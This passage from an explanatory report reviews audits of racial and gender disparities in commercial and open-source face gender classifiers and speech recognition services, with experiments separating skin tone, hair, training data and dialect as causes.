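
Three of the four services did better on #woman than on #man, the reverse of what Gender Shades had found among politicians. Age may be part of the reason if the Instagram users were younger than the politicians, because the algorithms NIST tested had done best on women in their twenties. The study did not sort the photographs by skin type, so it cannot show whether accuracy varied with skin colour.

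### Noisy and blurred photographs

Official portraits and carefully selected Instagram pictures are easier to classify than much of what customers upload. Two studies from 2021 tested the effect of deliberately degrading photographs.

*Two-Face* (2021) tested Amazon, Microsoft and Face++ on three collections: CelebSET, celebrity photographs from an earlier audit; FairFace, a large set of everyday pictures; and the Chicago Face Database, portraits taken against a plain background. The researchers altered the pictures with GIMP, a free image editor. Coloured noise, which scatters random specks over the image, reduced accuracy most on the celebrity photographs, and reduced it on all but one of the FairFace tasks. The gaps between groups also widened sharply. On altered portraits from the Chicago Face Database, Face++'s gender classifier had a disparity of 93 percent against Black women. A gap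 that large is possible only if the software misclassified almost every Black woman and correctly classified almost everyone in the best-served group.

*Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021) compared many kinds of image damage and expressed the results as odds ratios. The odds of an error are the number of wrong labels divided by the number of right ones, and the odds ratio is the odds for damaged pictures divided by the odds for intact ones. For random noise, the ratio was about 147 on one collection of photographs and about 8 on another. If a service mislabels 1 percent of intact pictures, a ratio of 147 means it mislabels about 60 percent of noisy ones, and a ratio of 8 means about 7 percent. Zoom blur had the opposite pattern, with a ratio below 3 on the first collection and about 29 on the second.

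These results make it hard to quote a single error rate for a product, since the rate depends so much on the pictures. They don't show how often customers encounter such large gaps, because customers rarely submit photographs with added coloured specks, and a badly lit security camera image differs from a good portrait in other ways too.

### Which companies still offer a gender label

Scheuerman and colleagues examined ten commercial image services in 2019. Eight returned a gender, while Google and the Bulgarian company Imagga did not. However, Google's separate feature for tagging objects in a picture could return gendered words like "lady".

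Since then, Microsoft has retired its gender label and IBM has left the face analysis business. Amazon still offers the label and describes it as best suited to statistics about groups, such as the percentage of women among a social network's users. This use avoids decisions about individuals, but errors that mostly go in one direction do not cancel out in a total. In a crowd with equal numbers of darker-skinned women and men, the 2018 version of Rekognition would have classified about a third of the people as women, assuming it made few mistakes on the men. According to AWS's *detect-faces* reference page, the software may also miss faces that are turned away or partly covered, which would leave those people out of the statistics.

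Several smaller companies also sell gender classification. Hive's *Demographic Attributes* page lists the labels "male", "female" and "other_gender". The third is for non-human faces and faces whose gender the software can't determine, so it is not a category for non-binary people. Kairos advertises gender detection on an undated page.

Companies rarely publish error rates by group. SAFR, which sells face recognition software, reports an accuracy of 98.3 percent on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, with error rates of 2.5 percent for one gender and 1.2 percent for the other. Its page does not make clear which rate applies to which gender, but the rates match the overall figure only if the 2.5 percent refers to men. The page gives no results by race or skin tone.

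No independent audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured the accuracy of any commercial service's gender label by race or skin type. No recent outside test shows whether Amazon has closed the 31.4-point gap that Raji and Buolamwini measured in 2018. Researchers still rely on old measurements. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025), a paper about software that misgenders people, took its figures for Amazon, Clarifai, IBM and Microsoft from the 2019 study by Scheuerman and colleagues, although Microsoft had withdrawn its label two years before the 2025 paper.

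### Free classifiers in 2026

More recently, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three popular classifiers that anyone can download for free, DeepFace, InsightFace and FairFace (which shares its name with the photograph collection), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. Instead of photographs, they used artificial faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion, a program that makes images from written descriptions. They requested 200 faces for each combination of gender and race (Asian, Black or White) and treated the gender in the description as the correct answer. The classifiers' error rates on faces from the newer version, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, are shown below in percent. The second row is calculated from the other figures.

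| Group | DeepFace | InsightFace | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 41.5 | 41.5 | under 1 |
| Asian and White women | 14.5 | 4.8 | under 1 |
| All men | 0.0 | 10.2 | 0.0 |

DeepFace and InsightFace had roughly the same problem that Gender Shades had found in commercial products nine years earlier, while FairFace hardly had it. Doh and colleagues also reported very high error rates for Black women on images from the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, but these rates are inconsistent with the averages they reported. InsightFace can't have classified 80.9 percent of all women correctly if it classified only 39.5 percent of Black women correctly, even with a perfect score on the rest.

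A weakness of this design is that the image generator can also make mistakes. If it draws a masculine face when asked for a woman, a classifier that labels the face male is counted as wrong. FairFace's results suggest that this did not happen often. Its labels matched the descriptions for nearly all of the same images, including those of men, so it wasn't simply labelling everyone female.

When the description was of an "unhappy" woman, DeepFace mislabelled about 90 percent of the faces from the newer generator, and InsightFace mislabelled 99 percent of those of Black women. Stable Diffusion tended to draw unhappy women as older, less groomed and without make-up. FairFace still classified at least 88.7 percent of women correctly under every negative description. Most of these faces must therefore have looked female enough for a classifier to recognize, even though DeepFace and InsightFace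 mislabelled them.

FairFace also does well on real photographs. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) measured 97.0 percent gender accuracy on the Chicago Face Database. On artificial faces showing six different emotions, FairFace correctly classified at least 97 percent of each gender. The two studies share two authors. Both used clear pictures of faces, so FairFace may not do as well on dark or blurred photographs.

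DeepFace's weaknesses matter for research because many studies use it to count men and women in pictures. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, had it label 8,000 artificial images of people at work and concluded that 76.4 percent showed men. One of them checked 50 of the images by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48. They argued that DeepFace would have to be implausibly inaccurate to explain their result. But if it missed women as often as it did in Doh and colleagues' test on the newer images, the true share of men would be about 69 percent. Men would still be a clear majority, but a check of 50 images is too small to distinguish 69 percent from 76.4 percent.

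### Sony's benchmark and general image models

Repeating the Gender Shades audit now requires another set of faces. The best candidate is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang, Andrews and colleagues created at Sony AI and described in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025). It has 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas, with 44.7 percent of the images from Africa. Everyone pictured consented to the use of their images for testing software, was paid, and can withdraw at any time. They reported their own pronouns, ancestry and skin type, so an auditor doesn't have to guess these from a photograph.

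Xiang and colleagues used the images to test software for eight tasks, but these did not include gender classification, and they did not test any company's online service. Software for finding faces in a picture did better on people who use "she" than on people who use "he", partly because one program had trouble detecting bald men. A gender audit that ignores undetected faces may therefore leave out more men than women, depending on the software.

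They also tested two general models that connect images with language. CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, picks the caption that best fits a picture. Given 16 captions related to gender, it chose a neutral one for 69 percent of the people who use "he" and 38 percent of those who use "she". It often got the gender wrong for people whose hairstyle was unusual for their gender, such as men with long hair. BLIP-2 answers questions about pictures. When the questions did not mention gender, it used the wrong pronoun about five times as often for people who use "she" as for people who use "he".

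Both models are several years old, and these results are not split by skin type, so they do not show whether darker-skinned women fare worst. There appear to be no similar figures for the general-purpose assistants of 2026. Auditors could use FHIBE to produce them, for both assistants and commercial gender classifiers, as long as they keep the groups broad. Dividing the images by pronoun, age, skin type and detailed ancestry at once produces 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer.

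## Experiments on why gender classifiers fail more on some faces

The groups that Gender Shades compared differed in more than skin tone, a problem statisticians call confounding. In the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, darker-skinned women had short hair more often than lighter-skinned women, and their make-up, facial features and lighting may have differed too. The check on South African members reduced the influence of country and photographer but did not remove the other differences.

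Lighting is especially hard to separate from skin tone. Kabbani and colleagues calculated standard image quality scores for images of people with different skin tones. Most scores hardly varied, but average brightness and dynamic range (the spread of tones in a picture) were lower for darker-skinned people, even in studio portraits.

Two teams ran controlled experiments to find the cause, one in 2018 and one in 2020. Both teams included employees of IBM or Amazon, whose products had done badly in the audits, and both concluded that skin tone by itself matters little.

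### Changing the skin tone of real photographs

Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, assembled their own set of portraits of 1,204 members of the six parliaments and sorted them into darker-skinned and lighter-skinned groups. They tested the August 2018 version of IBM's classifier, Watson, which gave each face a score from 0 (female) to 1 (male), with 0.5 as the cutoff between the two labels. Watson mislabelled 17.5 percent of darker-skinned women, 1.5 percent of lighter-skinned women and less than 1 percent of men. In the same month, Raji and Buolamwini had measured almost the same rate for darker-skinned women, 17.0 percent.

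The next step was to change the skin tone. A digital picture can store each pixel as one value for brightness and two for colour. In these portraits, light and dark skin had nearly the same colour values and differed almost entirely in brightness, so the researchers altered only the brightness, in two ways:

- **Simple shift.** They found the most common brightness among a face's skin pixels, calculated how far it was from a target, and added the difference to the picture's brightness values. This was fast, but some results looked artificial.
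- **Matched shift.** They took the whole range of skin brightness from another face and changed the picture as little as possible to match it. The results looked more natural, but each took up to a minute to compute, so they used only ten target faces.

They lightened the darker-skinned women, darkened the lighter-skinned women, and compared each woman's average new score with her original one.

| Group and method | Women | Score moved by 0.1 or less | Labels that changed |
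|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned, simple shift | 212 | 86.6% | 5 corrected |
| Darker-skinned, matched shift | 212 | 76.6% | 9 corrected |
| Lighter-skinned, simple shift | 296 | 96.3% | none |
| Lighter-skinned, matched shift | 296 | 92.1% | 2 became wrong |

Muthukumar and colleagues' conclusion that skin type by itself has a minimal effect is slightly too strong for the darker-skinned women. The matched shift corrected nine of Watson's roughly 37 errors on them, or about a quarter. It also moved their average score towards "female" by between 0.003 and 0.071 points (95 percent confidence interval). Most of the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women must still have another cause, because nine corrections would only narrow it from 16 points to about 12. It would narrow by less if lightening also caused new errors, but the paper doesn't report whether it did.

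The experiment doesn't rule out poor exposure as a cause of errors, because brightening a finished photograph can't restore detail that the camera lost by underexposing a face. It also can't show how Watson would have performed if IBM had trained it on different people. A company with few darker-skinned women in its training photographs also has few examples of their hairstyles and facial features, so its classifier might fail on these women however light their skin looks. The researchers ended by calling for more diverse training data.

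### Hair, lips and cheeks

The researchers noticed that most of the darker-skinned women Watson got wrong had short hair, 29 of 33 by their count. They labelled every woman's hair length by hand and found these error rates:

| | Short hair | Long hair | Share with short hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 25% | 8% | 72% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 10% | 0.5% | 46% |

Hair length accounts for only part of the gap. If short hair had been as rare among the darker-skinned women as among the lighter-skinned women, the overall error rate for darker-skinned women in this table would have been about 16 percent instead of 20, still far above the 5 percent for lighter-skinned women. These figures are rough because the table implies more errors than the paper reports elsewhere.

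The researchers also cropped the hair out of the pictures and trained new classifiers on the remaining faces. One, which used facial measurements from an IBM service, mislabelled 34 percent of darker-skinned women and 19 percent of lighter-skinned women. Two versions of another, built on a newer network, mislabelled 18 and 25 percent of darker-skinned women, and 2 and 5 percent of lighter-skinned women. A large gap can therefore appear without any hair in the picture. Muthukumar and colleagues concluded that hair is unimportant, but that doesn't follow, because their new classifiers had to rely on the face, while Watson could also use hair when it was visible.

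They then looked for the parts of the face that lead to each label. For each portrait, a program searched for the smallest set of image features that alone would produce the same label. Lips, eyes and cheeks were usually enough for "female", and the nose and forehead for "male". The lips often looked pink or red, perhaps because the training photographs showed celebrities wearing make-up. Since cheekbones and lips differ on average between women of European and African descent, the researchers suspected these features caused the gap.

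This is the weakest part of the study. The program needs access to a classifier's inner workings, which IBM's service didn't provide, so the researchers ran it on a simple network of their own. That network mislabelled almost 30 percent of darker-skinned women. The researchers had also altered skin to see whether the label changed, but they never did the same with lips or cheeks.

### Generating matched faces

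Hair length is much harder to change in a photograph than brightness, so Balakrishnan and colleagues generated artificial faces for *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They used StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. Changing the numbers changes the face, but the researchers first had to find out which changes affect which trait.

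They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people online to rate each one for skin tone, hair length, gender, age and other traits. From these ratings they calculated which direction to move the numbers to change each trait. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, because short hair and masculine features tend to go together in StyleGAN2's training photographs. They corrected each direction to remove such side effects as far as possible.

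They then produced 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set started from one face and contained every combination of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. The generator didn't always produce what they wanted, so raters checked these 8,000 faces too, with five people judging each trait. The researchers labeled the faces according to the raters' answers, so if they had asked for a woman but raters saw a man, the face counted as a man. After removing faces that looked fake, ambiguous or not yet adult, they had 5,335 left.

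The researchers tested two classifiers of their own, one trained on the celebrity photographs in CelebA and the other on the race-balanced FairFace collection. They left out commercial products because companies can change them without notice. On a copy of the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, both classifiers did much worse on darker-skinned women than on any other group, as commercial products had in earlier tests.

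On the matched faces, this pattern disappeared. Women still had higher error rates than men, and short-haired women higher rates than long-haired women, but darker skin made no consistent difference among women with the same hair length. To separate the traits further, the researchers fitted the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance that the classifier gets a face wrong and each x is 1 if the face has a certain trait, such as short hair, and 0 if it doesn't. Each b shows how much a trait raises or lowers the odds of an error when the other listed traits stay the same. Gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up all had clear effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. Both classifiers tended to make fewer mistakes on young and middle-aged adults than on children and older people.

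Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that the real photographs were misleading about the cause of the gap. They found almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair in the benchmark, so any comparison by skin tone also partly reflected hair length. How much of the gap this explains depends on what counts as short, since Muthukumar and colleagues classified 46 percent of the lighter-skinned women as having short hair.

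The generated faces have confounders of their own. When the program made a darker-skinned man look like a woman, it tended to add earrings, which the raters hadn't recorded. Earrings may make a face easier to classify as female, which could hide a real disadvantage for darker-skinned women. The program also tended to add a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which may be why long hair didn't seem to cause errors for men.

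The matching also limits the test, because a face with only its skin tone changed keeps the same nose, lips and cheeks. If classifiers have trouble with features common among Black women, the test can detect this only if the program generates enough faces with those features, and it tended to generate faces that looked white. The result is therefore good evidence about skin tone alone, at least for these two classifiers, but weak evidence about race.

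### What balanced training data changes

If a lack of training examples causes the errors, adding the missing faces should reduce them. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built the *FairFace* dataset to supply those faces. It has 108,501 pictures, mostly from Flickr, of people in seven racial groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped collecting pictures from the United States and Europe.

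Researchers trained the same type of network separately on FairFace and on three older face datasets, then tested all four versions on new pictures from Twitter, news organizations and protests. The table shows error rates in percent for four of the 14 groups, and the error gap in percentage points across all 14.

| Group | FairFace | UTKFace | LFWA+ | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 8.3 | 20.5 | 56.8 | 8.1 |
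| Black men | 4.2 | 9.1 | 2.6 | 18.1 |
| White women | 4.6 | 13.6 | 32.0 | 4.2 |
| White men | 3.3 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 17.1 |
| Error gap, all groups | 11.8 | 24.8 | 55.6 | 30.5 |

Training on FairFace gave the smallest gap, and the worst-served group was now East Asian men, with an error rate of 12.7 percent. A model trained on only 9,000 FairFace pictures still had a higher overall accuracy than the others, so the dataset's size doesn't fully explain the advantage. Racial balance may not fully explain it either, because FairFace also has more everyday pictures, which resemble the test pictures more than celebrity portraits do.

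A single group's error rate can mislead. The network trained on CelebA classified Black women as accurately as the one trained on FairFace, because it tended to predict "female" and misclassified men instead. The FairFace network was much more accurate overall, but with both datasets the error rate averaged over men and women was about 2 points higher for Black people than for White people, even though CelebA isn't balanced by race.

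Balanced data doesn't guarantee equal results. Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020), in *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, trained five networks on FairFace, and all five did worst on Black women. One network performed badly on women of every race. The other four mislabelled an average of 17 percent of Black women, 8 percent of White women and 6 percent of Middle Eastern women. The training pictures included 6,137 Black women and 2,847 Middle Eastern women, so the number of examples can't fully explain the gap.

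They also trained networks on UTKFace, where 59 percent of the training pictures showed men, and concluded that skewed data widens the gaps. The gap between men and women did widen. But average accuracy fell by about 15 points for White women and 14 for Black women, so the gap between these two groups stayed about the same. UTKFace contained slightly more Black women than White women. It was also about one eighth the size of FairFace, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from the skew.

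Krishnan and colleagues suggested facial shape as a cause. They marked 68 points on each of 7,000 faces, had a program sort the faces into clusters, and found that Black men and women mostly ended up together. They inferred that Black men's and women's faces are unusually similar in shape and therefore hard to tell apart. However, they didn't report the same test for men and women of any other race, so their result doesn't show that the similarity is unusual.

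### Finer balance and its costs

FairFace is balanced by race, but not by race, age and gender together. Its training pictures include 2,972 White women in their twenties and only 22 Middle Eastern women over 70, according to *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025). Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, combined several collections into a new one, BalancedFace, with more even numbers for these combinations. They then trained the same network on each of three collections, with these error rates in percent:

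| Group | UTKFace | FairFace | BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 45.0 | 35.0 | 27.9 |
| Black men | 7.5 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| White women | 17.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| White men | 19.9 | 25.3 | 24.0 |

The gap between Black and White women shrank from 28 points to about 6, which Bahiru and colleagues present as a success for balanced data. But the error rate for Black men more than tripled. Averaged over men and women, the error rate for Black people was about the same, 26 percent with UTKFace and 27 percent with BalancedFace, but the errors were now split evenly between men and women. Results for White people became slightly worse. The researchers seem to have tested each version of the network on pictures from the collection it was trained on, so some of the differences may come from the test pictures.

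An experiment by Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues in *Fairness Without Labels* (2025) had a similar side effect. They started with a free classifier that mislabelled 51 percent of women and 2 percent of men in a mostly East Asian test set. They had it label FairFace pictures, then trained it further on the labels it was most confident about. This left the error rate for women at 46 percent. When they instead used equal numbers of pictures labelled "male" and "female", the rate for women fell to 23 percent, but the rate for men rose from 3 to 18 percent. Overall accuracy still improved, from 76 to 80 percent.

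Using FairFace's correct labels worked better, with error rates of 20 percent for women and 5 percent for men. The gap almost disappeared only when Dong and colleagues added training pictures from the same collection as the test set, which lowered both error rates to about 4 percent. A racially balanced collection was less useful here than one that closely resembled the test faces. A company can't easily match its training pictures to its customers' pictures if it doesn't know whose pictures they will upload.

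Some newer methods are meant to change what a classifier learns without requiring race labels for the training pictures. Krishnan (2025), in *Leveraging Text Guidance for Enhancing Demographic Fairness in Gender Classification*, trains a network to judge whether a caption matches a face while it learns to classify gender, and reports smaller gaps than with earlier methods.

### Does it matter whether skin tone is the cause?

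These experiments weaken the claim that classifiers make mistakes because a face is dark. Balakrishnan and colleagues also argue that audits based on real photographs can mislead engineers. After seeing the results on politicians, a company might add more darker-skinned women to its training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues' results instead suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and perhaps older people. They didn't test this by training a classifier on such data.

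The opposing argument is that a woman labelled male is no better off if the error was caused by her hair rather than her skin tone. Suppose a classifier ignored skin tone and mislabelled every woman with short hair. Based on Muthukumar and colleagues' count of hair lengths, it would mislabel 72 percent of the darker-skinned women in their portraits and 46 percent of the lighter-skinned women. Changing the skin tone in a portrait would not change the result, but darker-skinned women would still be mislabelled more often. *Unbiased Model Prediction Without Using Protected Attribute Information* (Majumdar, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside face analysis, in which a model that is not given a person's race can still discriminate by postcode.

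One side is mostly asking whether a person would have received a different label if only their skin were different, while the other is mostly asking which people the software gets wrong most often. American discrimination law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment, where people are treated differently because of a trait such as race, and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that audits of real photographs give useful information about disparate impact among the people tested, but they object to using such audits to find causes or to predict error rates for other populations.

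The second objection is reasonable. If hair length causes many of the errors, the gap between darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women will be larger where their hairstyles differ more, so a gap measured among politicians won't apply everywhere. But the objection doesn't make the audit's error rates wrong. Buolamwini had already called for research on physical traits "beyond skin type", in a passage that Muthukumar and colleagues quote.

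Race could still explain the errors even if skin tone doesn't. Facial features and hair texture also vary with ancestry, and Kärkkäinen and Joo point out that skin colour is only one of the traits by which people perceive race. The experiments so far haven't ruled out that classifiers fail because they learned what women look like mainly from white celebrities. That cause would be racial, even though lightening a photograph wouldn't fix the error.

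## The 2020 audit of five speech recognition services

A speech recognizer receives only sound, so a racial gap in its errors has to come from differences in pronunciation, word choice or recording. Koenecke and colleagues tested the services of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 115 Americans, then tried to separate these possible causes. Rachael Tatman, a linguist at the University of Washington, had published two smaller tests in 2017.

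### Two smaller tests from 2017

Tatman (2017), in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*, used videos of the "accent tag", an internet fad in which people say where they are from and read out words whose pronunciation varies by region, such as "caramel" and "pecan". She picked eight men and eight women from each of five places (California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland) and checked YouTube's captions for all 80 people by hand.

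The captions were least accurate for Scottish speakers. They were also less accurate for women than for men, especially in New Zealand and New England. Single words are hard to recognize because the software can't use the rest of a sentence to identify them. Each person contributed only one home recording, so differences between microphones and rooms could have been mistaken for differences between groups of speakers.

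Earlier research had found high-pitched speech harder to recognize, so Tatman tested whether pitch explained the gender gap. She took a recording of one American woman reading the list and made six copies with the pitch raised or lowered by up to 60 hertz. Pitch had no clear effect, but YouTube made only 9 errors in 434 words across the seven recordings, too few to reveal one. (The paper gives this error rate as .002, but 9 in 434 is about .02.) The woman had read slowly and clearly into a headset, which may be why her captions were much more accurate than those for the accent-tag videos.

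Tatman had no information about the speakers' race and chose not to guess it. *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017) added race to the comparison and tested Microsoft's Bing Speech alongside YouTube. A literature review by Ngueajio and Washington (2022), *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, describes the sample as 39 people reading the same passage aloud. Eleven were from Alabama, eight from California and eight from Michigan, and twelve spoke "General American", an accent without strong regional features. The review's count by race covers only 38 of them: 13 white speakers, 8 African Americans, 4 people of mixed race, 1 Native American and the 12 General American speakers, whose race was unknown.

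YouTube's error rates differed reliably by race and dialect, and were lowest for white speakers and speakers of General American. Bing's rates also differed, but the differences could be due to chance. Neither service had a reliable gender gap, so the study did not replicate the one Tatman had found earlier. Ngueajio and Washington list gender among the disparities in Tatman and Kasten's study, which contradicts the study's abstract.

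With only eight African American speakers, the study could detect a large racial gap but not measure it precisely. The dialect result is also uncertain because the General American speakers were voice professionals, who may have done well because of their training rather than their accent. Bing's result is weak evidence that it served everyone equally. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (Kuhn, Kersken and colleagues, 2024) lists Bing's overall error rate in the 2020 audit as 45 percent, against 31 percent for YouTube, and a gap can easily go undetected in a small sample with that many errors.

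KUOW's *Turns out Siri might be racist* (2017), a public radio item about Tatman's research, gives an example of such errors. An African American man said that a woman "ate a bowl of porridge" and "washed her face in a hurry". The software wrote "a bowl of pores" and "watch the faith in a hurry". The full example has 6 errors in 21 words, a word error rate of 0.29, and most of the wrong words sound like the right ones. The headline is misleading, since neither of Tatman's studies tested Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

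### From interviews to matched snippets

Koenecke and colleagues needed recordings of ordinary conversation from many speakers. For Black speakers, they used CORAAL, a public collection of interviews that linguists recorded with people who speak African American English to varying degrees. The interviews came from Princeville, a rural, almost entirely African American community in North Carolina; Rochester, a city in western New York; and Washington, DC. For white speakers, they used interviews from Voices of California, a similar collection, recorded in Sacramento, the state capital, and rural Humboldt County.

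The researchers began with 108 CORAAL interviews and 109 from California. They kept only interviews with adults that were generally well recorded and, in California, only those with non-Hispanic white speakers. From each interview they extracted the longest stretches in which only the interviewee spoke, starting and ending at a natural pause. These snippets were at least 5 seconds long and at most 50, because some of the services couldn't handle longer files.

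The researchers standardized spelling and removed fillers. They also deleted the marks that human transcribers had left for unintelligible speech, because the services usually skipped those passages too. The marks appeared in 16 percent of the CORAAL snippets and 11 percent of the Californian ones. If a service had instead guessed at the unclear words, each guess would have counted as an insertion, which could have put Black speakers at a disadvantage. But the results were nearly identical when the researchers left out every snippet with questionable content. Leaving out snippets with hard-to-spell place names, such as "Humboldt", which the services regularly transcribed as "humble", also made little difference.

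After dropping snippets of fewer than five words, the researchers had 4,445 from 73 Black speakers and 4,372 from 51 white speakers. The two sets differed in speaker age, gender and snippet length, all of which can affect accuracy, so the researchers used propensity-score matching. They used a statistical model to estimate, from those three traits alone, how likely each snippet was to come from a Black speaker. They then paired snippets across the two groups if their estimates differed by no more than 0.001, used each snippet only once, and discarded the rest.

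This left 2,141 snippets per group, from 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The snippets averaged 17 seconds and totaled 19.8 hours. The average speaker was 45 years old, and men spoke in 44 percent of the snippets.

Matching means the gap can't be due to one group being older or having more men. It doesn't control for differences in region, recording equipment, topic or speaking speed. The Black speakers talked slightly faster, saying about 6 percent more words in roughly the same total time.

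### The gap by company and gender

The researchers ran the tests in spring 2019, according to the Stanford News article *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*. They paid to use the Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft services, and built an iPhone app to access Apple's, which was free. The companies did not disclose whether assistants such as Siri and Alexa used the same models, so the results may not apply to those products.

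The average word error rate across the five services was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Microsoft's service was the most accurate overall, with rates of 0.27 for Black speakers and 0.15 for white speakers, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 0.45 and 0.23. Apple's service may have been at a disadvantage because it transcribed the audio as it arrived, while the others appeared to process a whole snippet before returning a transcript.

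Every company's error rate for Black speakers was close to twice its rate for white speakers, but the gap was 12 percentage points for Microsoft and 22 for Apple. A Black customer could therefore avoid many errors by choosing a better service, but would still be at a disadvantage, because even the best service made more errors on Black speakers than the worst one made on white speakers.

The published standard errors for the two averages, 0.004 and 0.003, are probably too small. They appear to have been calculated as if every snippet were independent, although each Black speaker contributed about 29 snippets and each white speaker about 51. In the worst case, all of a person's snippets would be equally hard to transcribe, and the samples would amount to 73 and 42 observations, one per speaker. The standard errors would then be about 0.02 for each group and 0.03 for the gap. The gap of 0.16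 would still be more than five times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The researchers also split the averages by gender:

| Group | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Black men | 0.41 |
| Black women | 0.30 |
| White men | 0.21 |
| White women | 0.17 |

The services performed worst for Black men, whereas gender classifiers usually performed worst for darker-skinned women. The error rate for Black men was 24 percentage points higher than for white women. The researchers had matched Black speakers with white speakers but had not matched men with women, so they also fitted regression models that accounted for age and snippet length. In these models, the gender gap was still much larger among Black speakers than among white speakers.

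The studies described so far found different results for gender. Services made more errors on women's speech when the speakers read word lists, showed no reliable gender gap when they read a passage, and made more errors on men's speech in conversation. Koenecke and colleagues cite earlier research that also found more errors for men in conversation, probably because they spoke more informally, shortened more sounds and stumbled more often. People have less opportunity to do this when they read aloud, which may explain part of the difference between the studies. The studies also used different speakers and services, so the type of speech may not be the only reason.

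A group's average error rate doesn't show how many of its transcripts are too poor to use. Koenecke and colleagues averaged the five services' error rates for each snippet and counted the snippet as unusable if the result was above 0.5. By this measure, 23 percent of Black speakers' snippets (roughly 490) were unusable, compared with 1.6 percent of white speakers' snippets (roughly 34).

The unusable share is about 14 times as high for Black speakers, while the average error rate is less than twice as high. Such a contrast is common when a cut-off lies far above one group's average, because few of that group's results reach it. A different cut-off would give a different ratio. The 0.5 limit is also only an assumption about when a transcript is useful, and a snippet whose average error rate across the five services was above it may have been readable in Microsoft's version. Still, many transcripts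 of Black speakers' snippets were very bad, so the extra errors were not spread thinly over all of them.

### Dialect density at the five sites

The error rates varied widely among the Black speakers, and the researchers suspected that dialect was a reason. To check, they compared the 150 randomly chosen snippets that a linguist had coded for dialect features, 50 from each CORAAL site. In one snippet from Princeville, the speaker said: "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name". The linguist found five features:

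- The speaker dropped the last consonant of "at".
- "That" began with a sound closer to "d" than to "th".
- The "r" in "Enterprise" had become more like a vowel.
- "Name" lacked the plural "s".
- "Done" marked a completed action.

The first three are pronunciation features and the last two are grammatical features. The snippet has 13 words, so its dialect density is 5/13, or 0.38.

The table compares the average density at each site with the median word error rate, the value that half of the snippets exceeded.

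| Site | Speakers | Recorded | Dialect density | Median word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville | 21 | 2004 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Washington, DC | 39 | 2016 | 0.088 | 0.31 |
| Rochester | 13 | 2016 | 0.047 | 0.20 |
| Sacramento (white speakers) | 17 | 2014 | not measured | 0.18 |
| Humboldt County (white speakers) | 25 | 2017 | not measured | 0.15 |

Black speakers in Rochester used few features of African American English, and their error rate was almost as low as that of white speakers in Sacramento. Across all 150 coded snippets, those with more of these features also tended to have more errors. The average error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers therefore describes few individuals well. A Black speaker who uses little African American English might have only slightly more trouble with these services than a white Californian, though 13 people from one city are too few to establish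 this.

The error rate does not rise in proportion to dialect density. From Rochester to Washington, density rises by 0.04 and the median error rate by 0.11. From Washington to Princeville, density rises by 0.10 but the median error rate by only 0.07. Other factors probably also matter, such as which dialect features people use or how good the recordings are.

The counted features are also too rare to explain the gap if each causes only one error. There were about 11 per 100 words on average, while the software made 16 more errors per 100 words for Black speakers than for white speakers, so each feature would have to cause about one and a half errors. That is possible, since one wrongly recognized word can cause an error in the next, but rhythm, vowel sounds and other things the linguist did not count may also have added errors.

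Koenecke and colleagues also found that the Black men in the coded snippets had a higher average dialect density than the Black women, 0.13 against 0.096, which fits the men's higher error rate. But based on the standard errors they report, the difference is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Testing vocabulary and grammar

Koenecke and colleagues had only transcripts to work from, so they inferred by elimination whether the services' acoustic models or their language models caused the gap. They found no problem with the words or grammar large enough to explain it, and concluded that the acoustic models were the cause.

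The audit first tested whether missing vocabulary caused the gap, since a recognizer can't correctly transcribe a word that isn't in its vocabulary. The companies don't publish their vocabularies, but any word in a service's transcripts must be in its vocabulary. Google's transcripts, for example, contained 8,852 different words, which covered 98.7 percent of the words that the Black speakers said and 98.6 percent of those that the white speakers said. Coverage was between 98 and 99 percent for both groups with every service, so missing words can explain almost none of the 16-point gap.

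For grammar, the researchers used perplexity, the standard measure of how well a language model predicts a text. For a text of N words, x₁ to x_N, the formula is

perplexity = exp(−(1 / (N − 1)) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

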